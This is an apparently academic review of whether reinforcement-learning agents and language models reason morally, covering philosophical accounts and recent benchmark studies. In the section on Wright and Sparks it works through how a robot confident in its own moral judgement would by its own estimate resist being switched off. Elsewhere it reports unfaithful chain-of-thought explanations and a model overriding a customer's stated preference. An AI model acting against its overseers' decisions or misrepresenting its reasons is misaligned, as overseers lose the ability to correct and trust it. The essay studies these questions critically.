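In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) ask when it makes sense to call a learning agent's behaviour moral. They draw on metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what concepts like "right", "good" and "reason" have in common across morality, law and self-interest.

The argument begins by treating the reward as the agent's self-interest. An action is then good for the agent if it earns a positive reward, and right if it belongs to the strategy that earns the most reward overall. Morality is a different standard, and what is best for the agent may be morally wrong. A designer who wants to call the agent's behaviour moral therefore needs a second reward function that measures only moral goodness.

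In a version of the video game *Pac-Man*, researchers taught the player not to eat ghosts, which they intended as an example of ethical behaviour. The player derived its reward function from demonstrations, and that function mixed points for playing well with penalties for eating ghosts. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that this design provides no basis for calling the result moral. The taxi has a stronger basis because its design keeps violations separate from other rewards, although a parking rule is more a legal rule than a moral one.

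A separate moral reward can still reward the wrong actions. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss Cake or Death, a toy problem that David Abel and colleagues published in 2016. An agent does not know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. Baking earns 1 if baking is ethical, killing earns 3 if killing is ethical, and the agent can ask a companion first. Suppose both possibilities are equally likely, a wrong choice earns nothing and asking carries no penalty. The expected reward is then 0.5 for baking without asking, 1.5 for killing without asking and 2 for asking first. The agent learns to ask, which Abel and colleagues considered sensible. But if the companion says killing is ethical, the agent kills three people, which is the morally best action according to its reward function.

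Knoks and Slavkovik also doubt that a single number can represent moral reasons. Smoking a cigarette is good because it is pleasant and bad because it harms the smoker's health, but a single reward hides both facts. They prefer a design by Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that has a separate reward for each value, but they object that it ranks the values in a fixed order. A child's welfare matters more than a lunch appointment when the child is drowning, but keeping a promise might matter more than a small benefit to a child. GRACE has a similar difficulty with its rankings, though an advisor can add a more specific rule.

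Knoks and Slavkovik distinguish a right action from a fitting response, which requires the right kind of reason, and this distinction raises a problem for their own account. Someone who gives money to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying responds fittingly, while someone who gives because most doctors have brown eyes does not, even though the money does as much good. But when Knoks and Slavkovik apply this idea to reinforcement learning, they count a choice as fitting if it belongs to the best strategy. Both donors make the same choice in the same situation, so this test gives the same result for both. It can show that an agent's conduct is moral by the standard of a given reward function, but not whether the agent acts for the reason that makes the conduct right.

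### Must a moral agent be able to reject morality?

Podschwadek (2017), in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, asks what a machine would need in order to deserve moral praise. He imagines MU14, a maintenance robot in a military facility. Frank, a slightly drunk colleague, is blocking a doorway and refuses to move, and MU14 has a built-in taser. Podschwadek describes the robot's reasoning as three beliefs, each about the one before:

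1. Tasering Frank would clear the doorway.
2. It would be morally wrong to do what the first belief recommends.
3. It is right to accept the second belief as a valid reason to overrule the first.

If MU14 left Frank alone only because it might otherwise be scrapped, it would behave correctly but deserve no praise, like Kant's shopkeeper. Podschwadek calls the third belief normative endorsement. A robot that can form this belief by reflecting on its rules can also give it up the same way. It might notice that the rules contradict one another or give no guidance in many situations, and decide that they are a poor basis for action. It could then try to improve them, but it could also stop caring about morality. A manufacturer could prevent this by making the rules immune to reflection, but the robot would then be good only as a tool, the way a sharp knife is good.

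Podschwadek answers two objections. Most people act morally out of habit and rarely examine their beliefs in this way, but he thinks being able to is enough. He also does not require a will free from physical causes. People praise and blame those who can reflect on their reasons, and that reflection may have causes.

A more serious difficulty is that an agent may be able to reject any particular norm without being able to reject morality as a whole. Suppose a rule forbids MU14 to enter a laboratory without a permit, and someone has collapsed inside. The robot breaks the rule and later argues for changing it, because it cares about that person. It might revise every rule for reasons like this and still be unable to stop caring what happens to people. In 1980 the philosopher Susan Wolf argued that someone who cannot help doing the right thing for the right reasons can still deserve praise.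 If she is right, a morally autonomous agent must be able to find fault with norms, but it need not be able to become amoral.

Podschwadek could answer that a concern the robot cannot give up is only another setting chosen by its manufacturer. But a manufacturer could install the third belief as easily as the second. The objection would then be to how the robot got its values, regardless of whether it can reject them.

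### Could moral agents evolve?

Gudmunsen argues that a moral agent must respond adequately to moral reasons and be responsible for what it does, which requires autonomy. Artificial agents can meet the first condition in principle, but those that do usually fail the second because they defer to someone else's moral judgement. A person who always did what a wise friend advised might act well every time, but the moral judgements would be the friend's. The therapy assistant in GRACE depends on its advisor in much the same way.

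Gudmunsen argues that agents whose values come from a designer generally lack autonomy too, although a few special kinds of design might avoid this. The most promising alternative is evolution. Artificial life researchers create simulated organisms that vary, reproduce and compete. Humans came to respond to moral reasons through evolution, and artificial organisms might do so as well, without a designer choosing their values. Even if they did not become full moral agents, they might respond to some moral reasons from a non-human point of view. Gudmunsen hopes this would help people notice biases that all humans share.

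However, evolution favours traits that aid reproduction, and these need not be moral. Most of Axelrod's first simulations, for example, ended without a firm norm against cheating. A researcher who wanted moral organisms would have to choose an environment in which moral behaviour aids reproduction. She would then still be designing their values, but less directly. If she left the environment to chance, she would have little reason to expect moral organisms.

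It is also unclear why values should belong to an agent just because nobody planned them. People did not choose the sympathies that evolution gave them. If those sympathies are their own, it may be because people can examine them, act on some and resist others. A designed machine might be able to do the same with the values it started with, in which case it would not need to evolve to have values of its own.

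### Should machines judge which goals are good?

In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) argue that most AI research has too narrow an idea of rationality. In what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the standard model, people give a machine a goal and the machine finds an efficient way to achieve it. Russell warns that people may get exactly what they asked for, like King Midas, and regret it. He proposes machines that pursue what people want but remain uncertain about what that is. Wright and Sparks reply that people sometimes want pointless or bad things, so a rational machine should also consider which goals there is good reason to pursue. They do not claim that such a machine would be autonomous in Kant's sense, which machines may never be.

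This would give a machine much more say over its reasons than GRACE or the taxi has. It would also make the machine harder to control, as a simple version of Russell's argument for uncertainty shows. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. If the robot goes ahead, the expected value is 2. If it lets the owner decide and she knows what she wants, she will stop the plan if it is bad, which raises the expected value to 6. The robot therefore has a reason to let her switch it off.

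Wright and Sparks agree that uncertainty is important and think a machine's responsiveness to reasons would explain why. But the owner is an authority on what she wants, not necessarily on what is good. Suppose the numbers now stand for moral value, and the robot believes her moral judgement is no better than a coin toss. Letting her decide is then worth only 1, so by its own estimate the robot would do better to go ahead.

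Wright and Sparks could answer that a machine which responded properly to reasons would recognise good reasons to respect people's decisions, even mistaken ones. Perhaps it would, but people want an off switch mainly in case the machine reasons badly, and one that does might miss those reasons too.

### Asking how to treat machines instead

In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (2020), Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe suggested replacing the question of whether machines can be moral agents with the question of how far people should include machines in practices that normally involve moral agents, such as holding someone responsible. They thought the debate over the first question was stuck between philosophers who require a humanlike mind and philosophers who require only the right functions, and that it gave little help with practical decisions.

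A hospital considering the therapy assistant would have to decide whether the assistant may override a patient's wish without asking a doctor, and who is responsible if the decision is wrong. The hospital could make the doctor on duty responsible without first determining whether the assistant has beliefs, let alone whether Searle is right about symbols.

Still, sensible answers depend partly on what the machine can do. It makes sense to blame a nurse because she can see what she did wrong and act differently next time. If a patient's family reproached the assistant in GRACE, their complaint would not change its rules unless the advisor took it up. Behdadi and Munthe could accept this and say that the hospital needs to know about such specific abilities but does not need a general theory of moral agency. That may well be enough for the hospital, but not for someone who claims that the assistant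 reasons morally for itself, because that claim is about how the assistant reaches its decisions, regardless of how people treat it.

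## Do language models' moral answers show moral reasoning?

If a language model is asked whether Heinz should steal the drug, it will probably produce an answer that puts his wife's life above the druggist's profit, with a warning about the law and suggestions for other ways to find the money. The same answer from a student would suggest that she had thought about the case. But textbooks have printed the Heinz dilemma for decades, along with sample answers for each of Kohlberg's stages, so the model's answer could have come from them.

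Julia Haas and colleagues address this problem in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of a co-author's university, their central distinction is between moral performance, which means producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence, which means producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated speakers' knowledge of their language from what they actually say. For example, a tourist can read a perfect sentence from a phrasebook without knowing any grammar, while a tired native speaker can make grammatical mistakes.

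Haas and colleagues describe three obstacles to finding out whether a model is competent. One, the "facsimile problem", is that a model may reproduce patterns from its training data instead of reasoning about the case. Testers therefore need dilemmas that are new to the model, such as the article's own example of artificial insemination in a family with very complicated relationships.

Another obstacle is that many considerations interact in a moral judgement. Lying to one's wife is usually wrong, but it may be fine if the lie keeps her surprise party secret. The day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should respond to the party and ignore the day, so testers have to vary both relevant and irrelevant details. They also have to vary the format, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question.

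Finally, moral standards differ between cultures and between areas of life, and one model can produce arguments from several incompatible moral positions. If it defends Heinz to one user and condemns him to another, it may have no stable position, or it may have adjusted its answers to the perspective each user wanted.

Competence in this sense is close to one of the five requirements for autonomous moral reasoning, that an agent choose because of the reason it gives. It is not enough for autonomy, because a model could respond to all the right considerations and still be unable to question a norm. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also mentions a stronger kind of moral competence, which includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and concludes that current models lack it. The experiments below mostly test for the weaker kind.

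Testers can also underestimate a model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against dismissing an ability because a model does not show it in a recognisably human way. For example, a model that cannot answer a psychological test in the required format may still assign a high probability to the right answer. Comparisons with humans can also be unfair if the human participants get instructions and practice trials while the models get neither.

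### What researchers usually test

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate language models' moral competence.

| What the papers did | Number of papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Used a fixed set of cases | 66 | 96% |
| Compared the model's verdicts with a reference answer | 52 | 75% |
| Asked for justifications | 33 | 48% |
| Checked consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 | 41% |
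| Assessed the quality of the reasoning | 27 | 39% |
| Tested whether the model could tell that it needed more information | 3 | 4% |

Fixed cases make the facsimile problem worse, because developers may train later models on text that contains the cases and their answers. Reference answers usually come from paid online workers or experts, but reasonable people disagree about most difficult moral questions. A model that gives a minority answer therefore loses points even if its argument is good.

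Snoswell and colleagues are most critical of how researchers write the cases. A typical dilemma is a few sentences long and includes almost no morally irrelevant detail. They compare this to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model and then grading it on the rest. By their count, only Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), gave models a raw stream of information and left them to identify the moral issues.

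None of the 69 papers examined whether the models' justifications were the basis of their verdicts. This is the most serious gap for a claim about moral reasoning. In half the papers, the models were not asked to justify their verdicts, and the rest could show at most that the model had written a good justification.

### Do models reason at Kohlberg's highest stages?

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave six dilemmas to 13 language models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The dilemmas included the Heinz dilemma and others about a runaway trolley, stolen food and a broken promise. The models received each dilemma in three ways: as a plain question, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. Other language models then assigned each answer to one of Kohlberg's six stages.

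| Stage | Language models' answers | Human reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

Eighty-six per cent of the answers were at Stages 5 and 6, where people appeal to rights and universal principles. How the models were asked and how large they were made little difference. Even the smallest, Ministral 8B, averaged 5.17. Kasat and colleagues suggest that training that rewards answers people approve of teaches models the language of mature moral judgement but not the reasoning behind it, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

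The explanation is plausible, but some of the evidence for it is weak. Kasat and colleagues argue that if models developed moral reasoning, larger ones would move through the stages as children do, and most answers would end up at Stage 4. But a large model is not an older version of a small one, and both learn from text that already contains the arguments of philosophers and judges. There is no obvious reason why either would start by reasoning about punishment as a young child does. The missing sequence suggests that models don't meet the disputed requirement that moral reasoning come from development, but it is weak evidence about how they reason now.

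Kasat and colleagues also treat the models' consistency as a bad sign, because each model answered at nearly the same stage in all six dilemmas. They cite research in which people's stage varied with the subject. But Kohlberg thought of a stage as a general way of thinking, so his theory predicts that a person will reason at roughly the same stage about a theft as about a promise. Answers at the same stage can also have quite different content. A Stage 5 thinker might talk about the right to life in one case and the trust that contracts depend on in another.

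The paper also reports an intraclass correlation above .90 for every model, but the calculation described in its appendix treats the models as subjects and the dilemmas as raters, which gives one figure for the whole group. That figure is high when the models that score best on one dilemma also score best on the others, and it would not change if every model scored a full stage lower on the stolen-food dilemma.

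The scoring is another weakness. The three judges (versions of GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3) had only the text of each answer, whereas Kohlberg's interviewers could ask what someone meant by a "right to life". No human scorer checked the judges' classifications. Their average scores were similar, between 5.35 and 5.47, but they may still have disagreed about particular answers. All three may also have been swayed by the same impressive vocabulary. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend a comparison with human scorers.

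The judges also placed 31 per cent of the answers at Stage 6, which Kohlberg had dropped from his manual. This makes the comparison with people doubtful. The human figures are only round estimates, which Kasat and colleagues attribute partly to the Moral Machine experiment. That experiment asked people whom a self-driving car should spare and did not measure Kohlberg's stages.

The paper summarises the difference between models and people with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. One figure shows individual models ranging from 0.20 to 0.76, while another shows every model above 0.60, so at least one is wrong. The models' answers clearly sound more like Stage 5 than most adults' answers do, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

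The models' arguments and choices were generally fairly closely associated. The most relevant finding is that some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave Stage 5 or 6 arguments but then chose actions that seemed more typical of Stage 3 or 4. This mismatch was smallest in large models trained to reason at length.

If a model's choice contradicts its argument, the argument probably did not produce the choice. However, Kohlberg assigned stages to reasons, not verdicts, so it is unclear how an action can belong to a stage. An argument that life outweighs property, followed by advice that Heinz let his wife die, would be stronger evidence than a mismatch between stages. A stage-based score cannot distinguish such a contradiction from a choice that only sounds conventional.

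### Can models say what matters in a dilemma?

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) scores the analysis in a model's answer rather than its verdict or moral stage. Professional philosophers wrote a list of criteria for a good analysis of each of 1,000 dilemmas. For the Heinz dilemma, a criterion might be that the answer considers the druggist's claim to his invention. A language model judges which of the weighted criteria an answer meets, so the model being tested can score well whatever it recommends.

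The best models met only about three quarters of the weighted criteria. In a post presenting the benchmark, Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) state that language models do not fundamentally understand the values people project onto them. No score of this kind could establish that claim, because a person who wrote a short answer might also leave out a quarter of a philosopher's points.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) made a similar objection. (Lazar also co-wrote the critical survey.) The philosophers had to list everything a good analysis might contain, whereas the models had to write an analysis. Zhu and Lazar therefore gave the models the philosophers' task and measured, on a sample of 100 dilemmas, how much of the philosophers' lists the models' lists covered.

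| Model | Coverage by the model's list of criteria | Score for its open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The three large models identified considerably more of the philosophers' points than they included in their open answers, which is good evidence that those answers understate what the models can identify. A writer whose essay on Heinz leaves out the druggist's other customers may have thought of them and decided they did not matter much.

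The lower half of the table makes the result harder to interpret. Llama 3.2 3B, a very weak model by current standards with only 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), still covered 81 per cent, and Llama 3.1 8B did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Cronbach and Meehl expected a good test to separate groups that differ in the construct. The lists barely separate these models, whereas on the open answers every large model scored at least 9.8 points higher than every small one.

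Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have enough moral knowledge to identify most of what matters. That may be true, but the task could also be too easy. Points like "considers how the decision affects everyone involved" suit almost any dilemma, and a lenient judge might count them as meeting a more specific criterion. One test would be to score a list against the criteria for a different dilemma. If a list written for the Heinz dilemma also met most of the criteria for a case of office gossip, the high scores would depend little on the details of either dilemma.

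A list of considerations also leaves out the hardest part of moral reasoning, which is weighing them. Zhu and Lazar themselves write that moral reasoning means organising the relevant considerations into a coherent analysis rather than naming as many as possible. Heinz already knows that his wife may die and that theft is illegal. He needs to decide which matters more and why, and a model can list both facts without addressing that question.

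Zhu and Lazar then counted the points that only one side made, using 11 models and 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the philosophers. They found 5,748 points that only a model made and 2,542 that only a philosopher made. Many of the models' extra points concern how to present an analysis, such as framing the dilemma in a balanced way or giving practical steps. Without the categories for practical wisdom and for humility about one's knowledge, the totals fall to 2,360 and 1,715. Some of the models' remaining additions are plainly moral. Models mentioned deception or manipulation 185 times where the philosophers had not, while philosophers mentioned it 23 times where the models had not.

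The philosophers' criteria also had faults. MoReBench's instructions required each criterion to describe something most good answers would include. Zhu and Lazar, using two language models, judged 44 per cent of the criteria too specific and rewrote them. Some had combined several requirements, such as a solution that was both "suitable and humane". With the revised criteria, the average score for open answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent.

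Easier criteria raise scores, so the increase supports Zhu and Lazar only if the rewritten criteria still test for what good moral reasoning requires. Language models proposed and approved the changes and judged the answers, which makes a human check especially important. The new criteria also don't distinguish much between models. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84.2. Gemma also outscored Claude under the original criteria, so the rewriting did not create this problem.

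Nobody knows how well people would do on the same dilemmas. Zhu and Lazar point out that a score of 60 per cent could therefore be below, equal to or above human performance. They also accept that their results concern tidy written cases and do not settle whether a model reaches its judgements for the right reasons.

### Do irrelevant details change the answer?

MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* observes that researchers reach different conclusions about the same kind of system because they define moral competence differently. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) defined it by whether a model's decisions stay the same when only the wording changes and respond sensibly when something important changes. Their definition doesn't use a list of correct points.

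Libert and colleagues tested nine models in three simulated jobs. In one, an agent monitoring a chemical plant detects a leak. An engineer wants it to intervene, but it has been instructed to wait for approval. In another, the agent may recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who has already refused one because of the cost. In the third, a bank customer wants a direct answer about data, but the agent has been told to handle such requests by sending a link. They wrote five paraphrases of each scenario and five levels of stakes, such as a larger leak or a higher price, and ran each combination 100 times.

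Paraphrasing had the largest effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which almost always took the action under one wording and almost never under another with the same stakes, a difference of 99 percentage points. GPT-5.4 had a maximum difference of 97 points, and only one of the nine models stayed below 50. A tester who used a single paraphrase could have reported either behaviour as the model's moral policy. Libert and colleagues say that such a report lacks construct validity, because a figure for one wording does not represent what the model does in general.

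The models responded much better to the stakes. Libert and colleagues measured this by taking the net change in how often a model recommended a plan between the lowest and highest stakes, and dividing it by the total movement between successive levels. If a model recommends the expensive plan in 90, 70, 40, 10 and 30 per cent of runs as the price rises, the net change is 60 points and the total movement is 100, so it scores 0.6. A fall with no reversals would score 1. The score was at least 0.9 in 22 of 27 combinations of model and scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the plan 96 per cent of the time when the extra cost was trivial, and 2 per cent when it would take half the customer's pension.

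It is therefore too simple to say that the models respond only to wording. Libert and colleagues leave two explanations open, and the data fit both. A model may have a fairly stable policy that its wording-dependent errors partly hide. Or there may be no policy behind its behaviour, since producing each word from the previous ones makes every decision depend on wording. But the smooth response to the customer's pension seems easier to explain if some kind of concern for her, or at least a learned rule about such customers, affects the decision.

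A model can also pass these tests without reasoning. Several models scored almost perfectly on the chemical leak case because they did what the engineer wanted, however small or large the leak was, and decided correctly when extra information settled the matter. A one-line rule such as "do what the engineer asks unless there is no need" could produce the same pattern. A model can also be too consistent. In the bank customer case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 favored openness so strongly that it still chose to give details after the legal team had reported errors in the documents and the customer had said he would rather read the policy online.

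Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, looked for instability in models' moral comparisons. They gave five models pairs of short descriptions of acts, each of which broke one of seven moral principles, and asked which act was worse. If a model picks wounding a civilian as worse than destroying a temple, and destroying a temple as worse than damaging an ally's tank, it should also pick wounding the civilian as worse than damaging the tank. Choices that lack this property, called transitivity, cannot come from a single scale of wrongness.

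Each model had 12 sets of comparisons, covering six levels of severity with the two descriptions in either order. Wasson and colleagues measured each model's preference by the probabilities it gave to answering "1" or "2". A single ranking predicted the more probable answer every time in 36 of the 60 sets. Only 8 sets still fitted when the model also had to give that answer at least 90 per cent of the time.

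The models may draw on several rankings. Haas and colleagues think a model with many different users should be able to accommodate more than one set of moral commitments. Wasson and colleagues also tested for a mixture of consistent rankings, but only 13 of the 60 sets of answers could have come from one.

Swapping the two descriptions changed the ranking, or the pattern of inconsistencies, in 26 of 30 cases. At one level of severity, the model Grok ranked physical harm first among wrongs in one order and second from last in the other. Hardly anyone would defend a moral judgement that depends on which option is listed first, even though some philosophers, such as Larry Temkin, doubt that "worse than" must always be transitive.

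When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's results, the rankings of four of the five models became consistent. All four put physical harm first and disloyalty last, as most people do. An invented example shows how averaging can make a ranking consistent. The figures are the probabilities that a model calls the first action worse.

| Comparison | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wounding a civilian or destroying a temple | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
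| Destroying a temple or damaging an ally's tank | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Wounding a civilian or damaging an ally's tank | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

In Set 1, the model's answers rank the civilian as worse than the temple, the temple as worse than the tank, and the tank as worse than the civilian. Set 2 has the same cycle in reverse. The averages rank the civilian first and the tank last, but the answers in neither set follow that order. A researcher who saw only the averages might conclude that the model shares most people's values.

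These results have limits. Wasson and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning because they needed the probabilities of the first word. A model that can think before answering might be more consistent. The descriptions of physical harm were also more severe than those of disloyalty at every level, so a ranking of principles may partly reflect severity. People's moral judgements also change with wording and order, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether models' judgements change more.

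Libert and colleagues report that other studies, including Oh and Demberg's *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025), have found that superficial changes affect models' answers to moral dilemmas. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 experiment by Shaw and colleagues in which unrelated emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in cases that were not very ambiguous. If a judge gave harsher sentences after hearing a sad song, we would not conclude that she cannot reason about justice, but we would want to know how often this happens before relying on her verdicts.

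### Can models notice what matters without help?

In real life, nobody points out which facts are morally important. Suppose a language model sorts a manager's email, and one of 200 messages mentions that a warehouse fire door is locked. The model might file that message under "maintenance" even if it could explain why locked fire doors are dangerous.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested this ability separately by scoring models on how well they identified the morally relevant features of a case, weighed them and combined them into a judgement, and comparing the results with those of ethicists. Zhu and Lazar summarise the study as finding that, under favourable conditions, people judged the models' reasoning to be at least as good as human reasoning. But Libert and colleagues cite the same study for its finding that models failed to separate relevant features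 from irrelevant detail.

Both findings can be true, and together they help explain why the evidence on language models seems so contradictory. MoReBench gives a model a dilemma that somebody has already recognised as one. The model responds at length, and a reader may assume that it would also have detected the problem unprompted, an assumption that the warehouse email tests.

Models also do poorly when the information is visual. Zhu and Lazar mention EgoNormia, a 2025 test by Rezaei and colleagues that asks about physical and social norms in first-person videos. The best video-capable models scored far below humans. Part of the difficulty may be visual, since a model that fails to detect a wet floor cannot work out that it should warn someone. Even video clips make the task easier, because a person has already cut them to the moment when something happens.

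A related skill is knowing when to ask for more information. Someone who reads that Heinz's wife is dying might ask whether a hospital could provide the drug, or whether she wants the treatment. Most tests cannot give credit for such questions because the model must answer in a single turn. Researchers seem to know little about whether models would ask them, given the survey's figure of 4 per cent.

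### Does the stated reason produce the choice?

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Kasat and colleagues cite two studies that give reason to doubt that this text records how the model reached its decision. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found that such explanations can misrepresent what caused an answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found the same problem in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, both trained specifically to reason.

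Haidt similarly claimed that people often judge first and look for arguments afterwards. Models and people can therefore both give unfaithful explanations, so a model's moral argument, like a person's, is weak evidence of why it chose as it did.

Researchers can inspect a model's internal workings in ways that are not possible with a person. According to Kasat and colleagues, Sebastian Schacht and Carsten Lanquillon (2025) identified groups of artificial neurons that specialise in particular moral concerns. They used ablation, switching off parts of the network and observing what changed.

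Switching off groups of neurons is a promising way to gather evidence because it tests causes directly. Suppose switching off the neurons associated with harm made a model indifferent to whether Heinz's wife lived, but left its grammar and knowledge of medicine intact. Its concern for her would then seem to affect its decision. But those neurons might be needed only for using words like "hurt" and "suffer", in which case switching them off could change how the model describes its choices without changing the choices themselves. To rule this out, researchers would have to look at what the model does as well as what it writes.

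Even a clear result would not establish whether a model reasons autonomously. A model may represent harm internally and avoid it because its developers rewarded it for doing so. That could be enough for moral competence as Haas and colleagues define it, but an autonomous reasoner would also need to be able to find fault with what its developers rewarded.

### Would newer models do better?

The studies tested models of different ages, and most left out at least one major developer's best model of the time.

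| Study | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Some others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kasat and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout |
| Zhu and Lazar | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 |
| Libert and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 |
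| Wasson and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | None | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, so the exact scores describe systems that many users no longer use. It is less clear whether the newer models have the same weaknesses. In Kasat and colleagues' study, the mismatch between arguments and choices was smallest in models with more training in reasoning. GPT-5.2 was by far the most orderly of Wasson and colleagues' five models, but reversing the options still changed its rankings at half the levels of severity.

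However, progress in other areas does not guarantee progress here. GPT-5.4 had the lowest average score of Libert and colleagues' nine models, below the much older Llama 3.3, though a perfect score on the chemical leak raised Llama 3.3's average considerably. Three scenarios are too few for a reliable ranking. But a more capable model takes more of a situation into account, which gives it more ways to be right and also more irrelevant details to react to.

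## How can a claim to represent moral reasoning be tested?

An agent can make good moral choices because it fears punishment, acts from habit or copies people who chose well. A test of moral reasoning therefore has to be one that agents of these other kinds would fail. Cronbach and Meehl's advice on psychological tests suggests a procedure in five steps:

1. Name the construct and the theory it comes from.
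2. Map each part of the theory to a part of the model.
3. Look for rival mechanisms that could produce the same behaviour, and derive predictions on which they differ.
4. Intervene on one cause at a time to see which predictions hold.
5. Report the failures as well as the successes.

### What exactly is the claim?

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) argues that machine-learning researchers often skip the first step of measurement, which is to define the concept. The paper distinguishes the background concept, which covers everything people mean by a word, from the systematised concept, which is one explicit definition. Researchers can then choose a measuring instrument that fits the definition and take measurements with it. For moral autonomy, the background concept includes everything from Kant to self-determination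 theory. A researcher might systematise it as "stops for the sake of the people on the crossing", use a set of traffic scenes as the instrument, and record one choice per scene as the measurements.

This makes it easier to see what people disagree about. A Kantian might accept that the scenes fairly test the definition but reject the definition itself, and no further data from the scenes would change her mind.

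The evidence a claim needs also depends on how far it goes beyond what the researcher measured. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its success is reasonable evidence that it can also answer questions from an algebra textbook, but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert. Similarly, a tester can directly observe that an agent stops at red lights when no police are about, but the claim that the agent has made the rule its own is about a construct, which can't be observed directly.

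Suppose a modeller claims that a simulated driver identifies with the rule, in the sense of self-determination theory. The modeller then has to match at least three parts of the theory to parts of the program: the rule, its purpose, and the effect of the purpose on what the driver does. The program might store the purpose as a number representing the danger to people on the crossing. If nothing connects that number to the driver's choice, the program lacks what distinguishes identification from obedience. The modeller should also look for parts of the program that have no counterpart in the theory, such as EMIL-I-A's requirement of ten identical calculations. With a language model, the researcher has to guess which internal states represent the danger and then test the guess.

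### Four drivers at a red light

The following example is invented. A driver who runs a red light gains 4 in time saved, and the fine is 10. If the chance of detection is *p*, running the light is worth 4 − 10*p* on average, which is negative when *p* is above 0.4. Four simulated drivers approach the light:

- **The avoider** cares only about time and fines.
- **The norm-holder** has made the rule its own because the rule protects people on the crossing.
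- **The creature of habit** stops whenever the light is red.
- **The talker** does what most drivers have done in similar scenes. A separate part of its program then explains the choice as concern for people's safety.

At a detection rate of 0.5, running the light is worth −1 and all four drivers stop. At 0.1, running the light is worth 3, so the avoider drives on and the other three still stop.

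More trials at 0.5 would not help. Suppose every driver makes a mistake in 10 per cent of trials. At 0.5, the avoider and the norm-holder each stop 90 per cent of the time, so even a thousand trials would give the tester no reason to prefer one explanation. At 0.1, the norm-holder still stops 90 per cent of the time but the avoider only 10 per cent. Each stop then multiplies the odds in favour of the norm-holder by nine, and two stops multiply them by 81. However, the creature of habit also stops 90 per cent of the time at 0.1, so the tester needs other tests to rule it out:

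- **Remove the sanction.** The tester lowers the chance of detection from 0.5 to 0.1.
- **Create an emergency.** With detection back at 0.5, an ambulance comes up behind. The crossing is empty, and the driver can make way only by running the light.
- **Set two duties in conflict.** The driver has promised to collect a friend's child from the station and comes across an injured cyclist. In version A, the cyclist is badly hurt and the child is with a teacher. In version B, the cyclist has a grazed knee and the child is alone after dark. The law punishes drivers who leave an accident but not those who break a promise.
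- **Change the fact that the stated reason cites.** The driver says it stops because someone might step onto the crossing. With detection at 0.1, the tester fences off the crossing so that nobody can, and leaves the light red.

| Driver | Remove the sanction | Create an emergency | Set two duties in conflict | Change the fact cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Avoider** | Drives on | Waits, because the expected fine is still 5 | Stays with the cyclist in A and B | Drives on with or without the fence |
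| **Norm-holder** | Stops | Makes way | Stays with the cyclist in A, collects the child in B | Stops without the fence, drives on with it |
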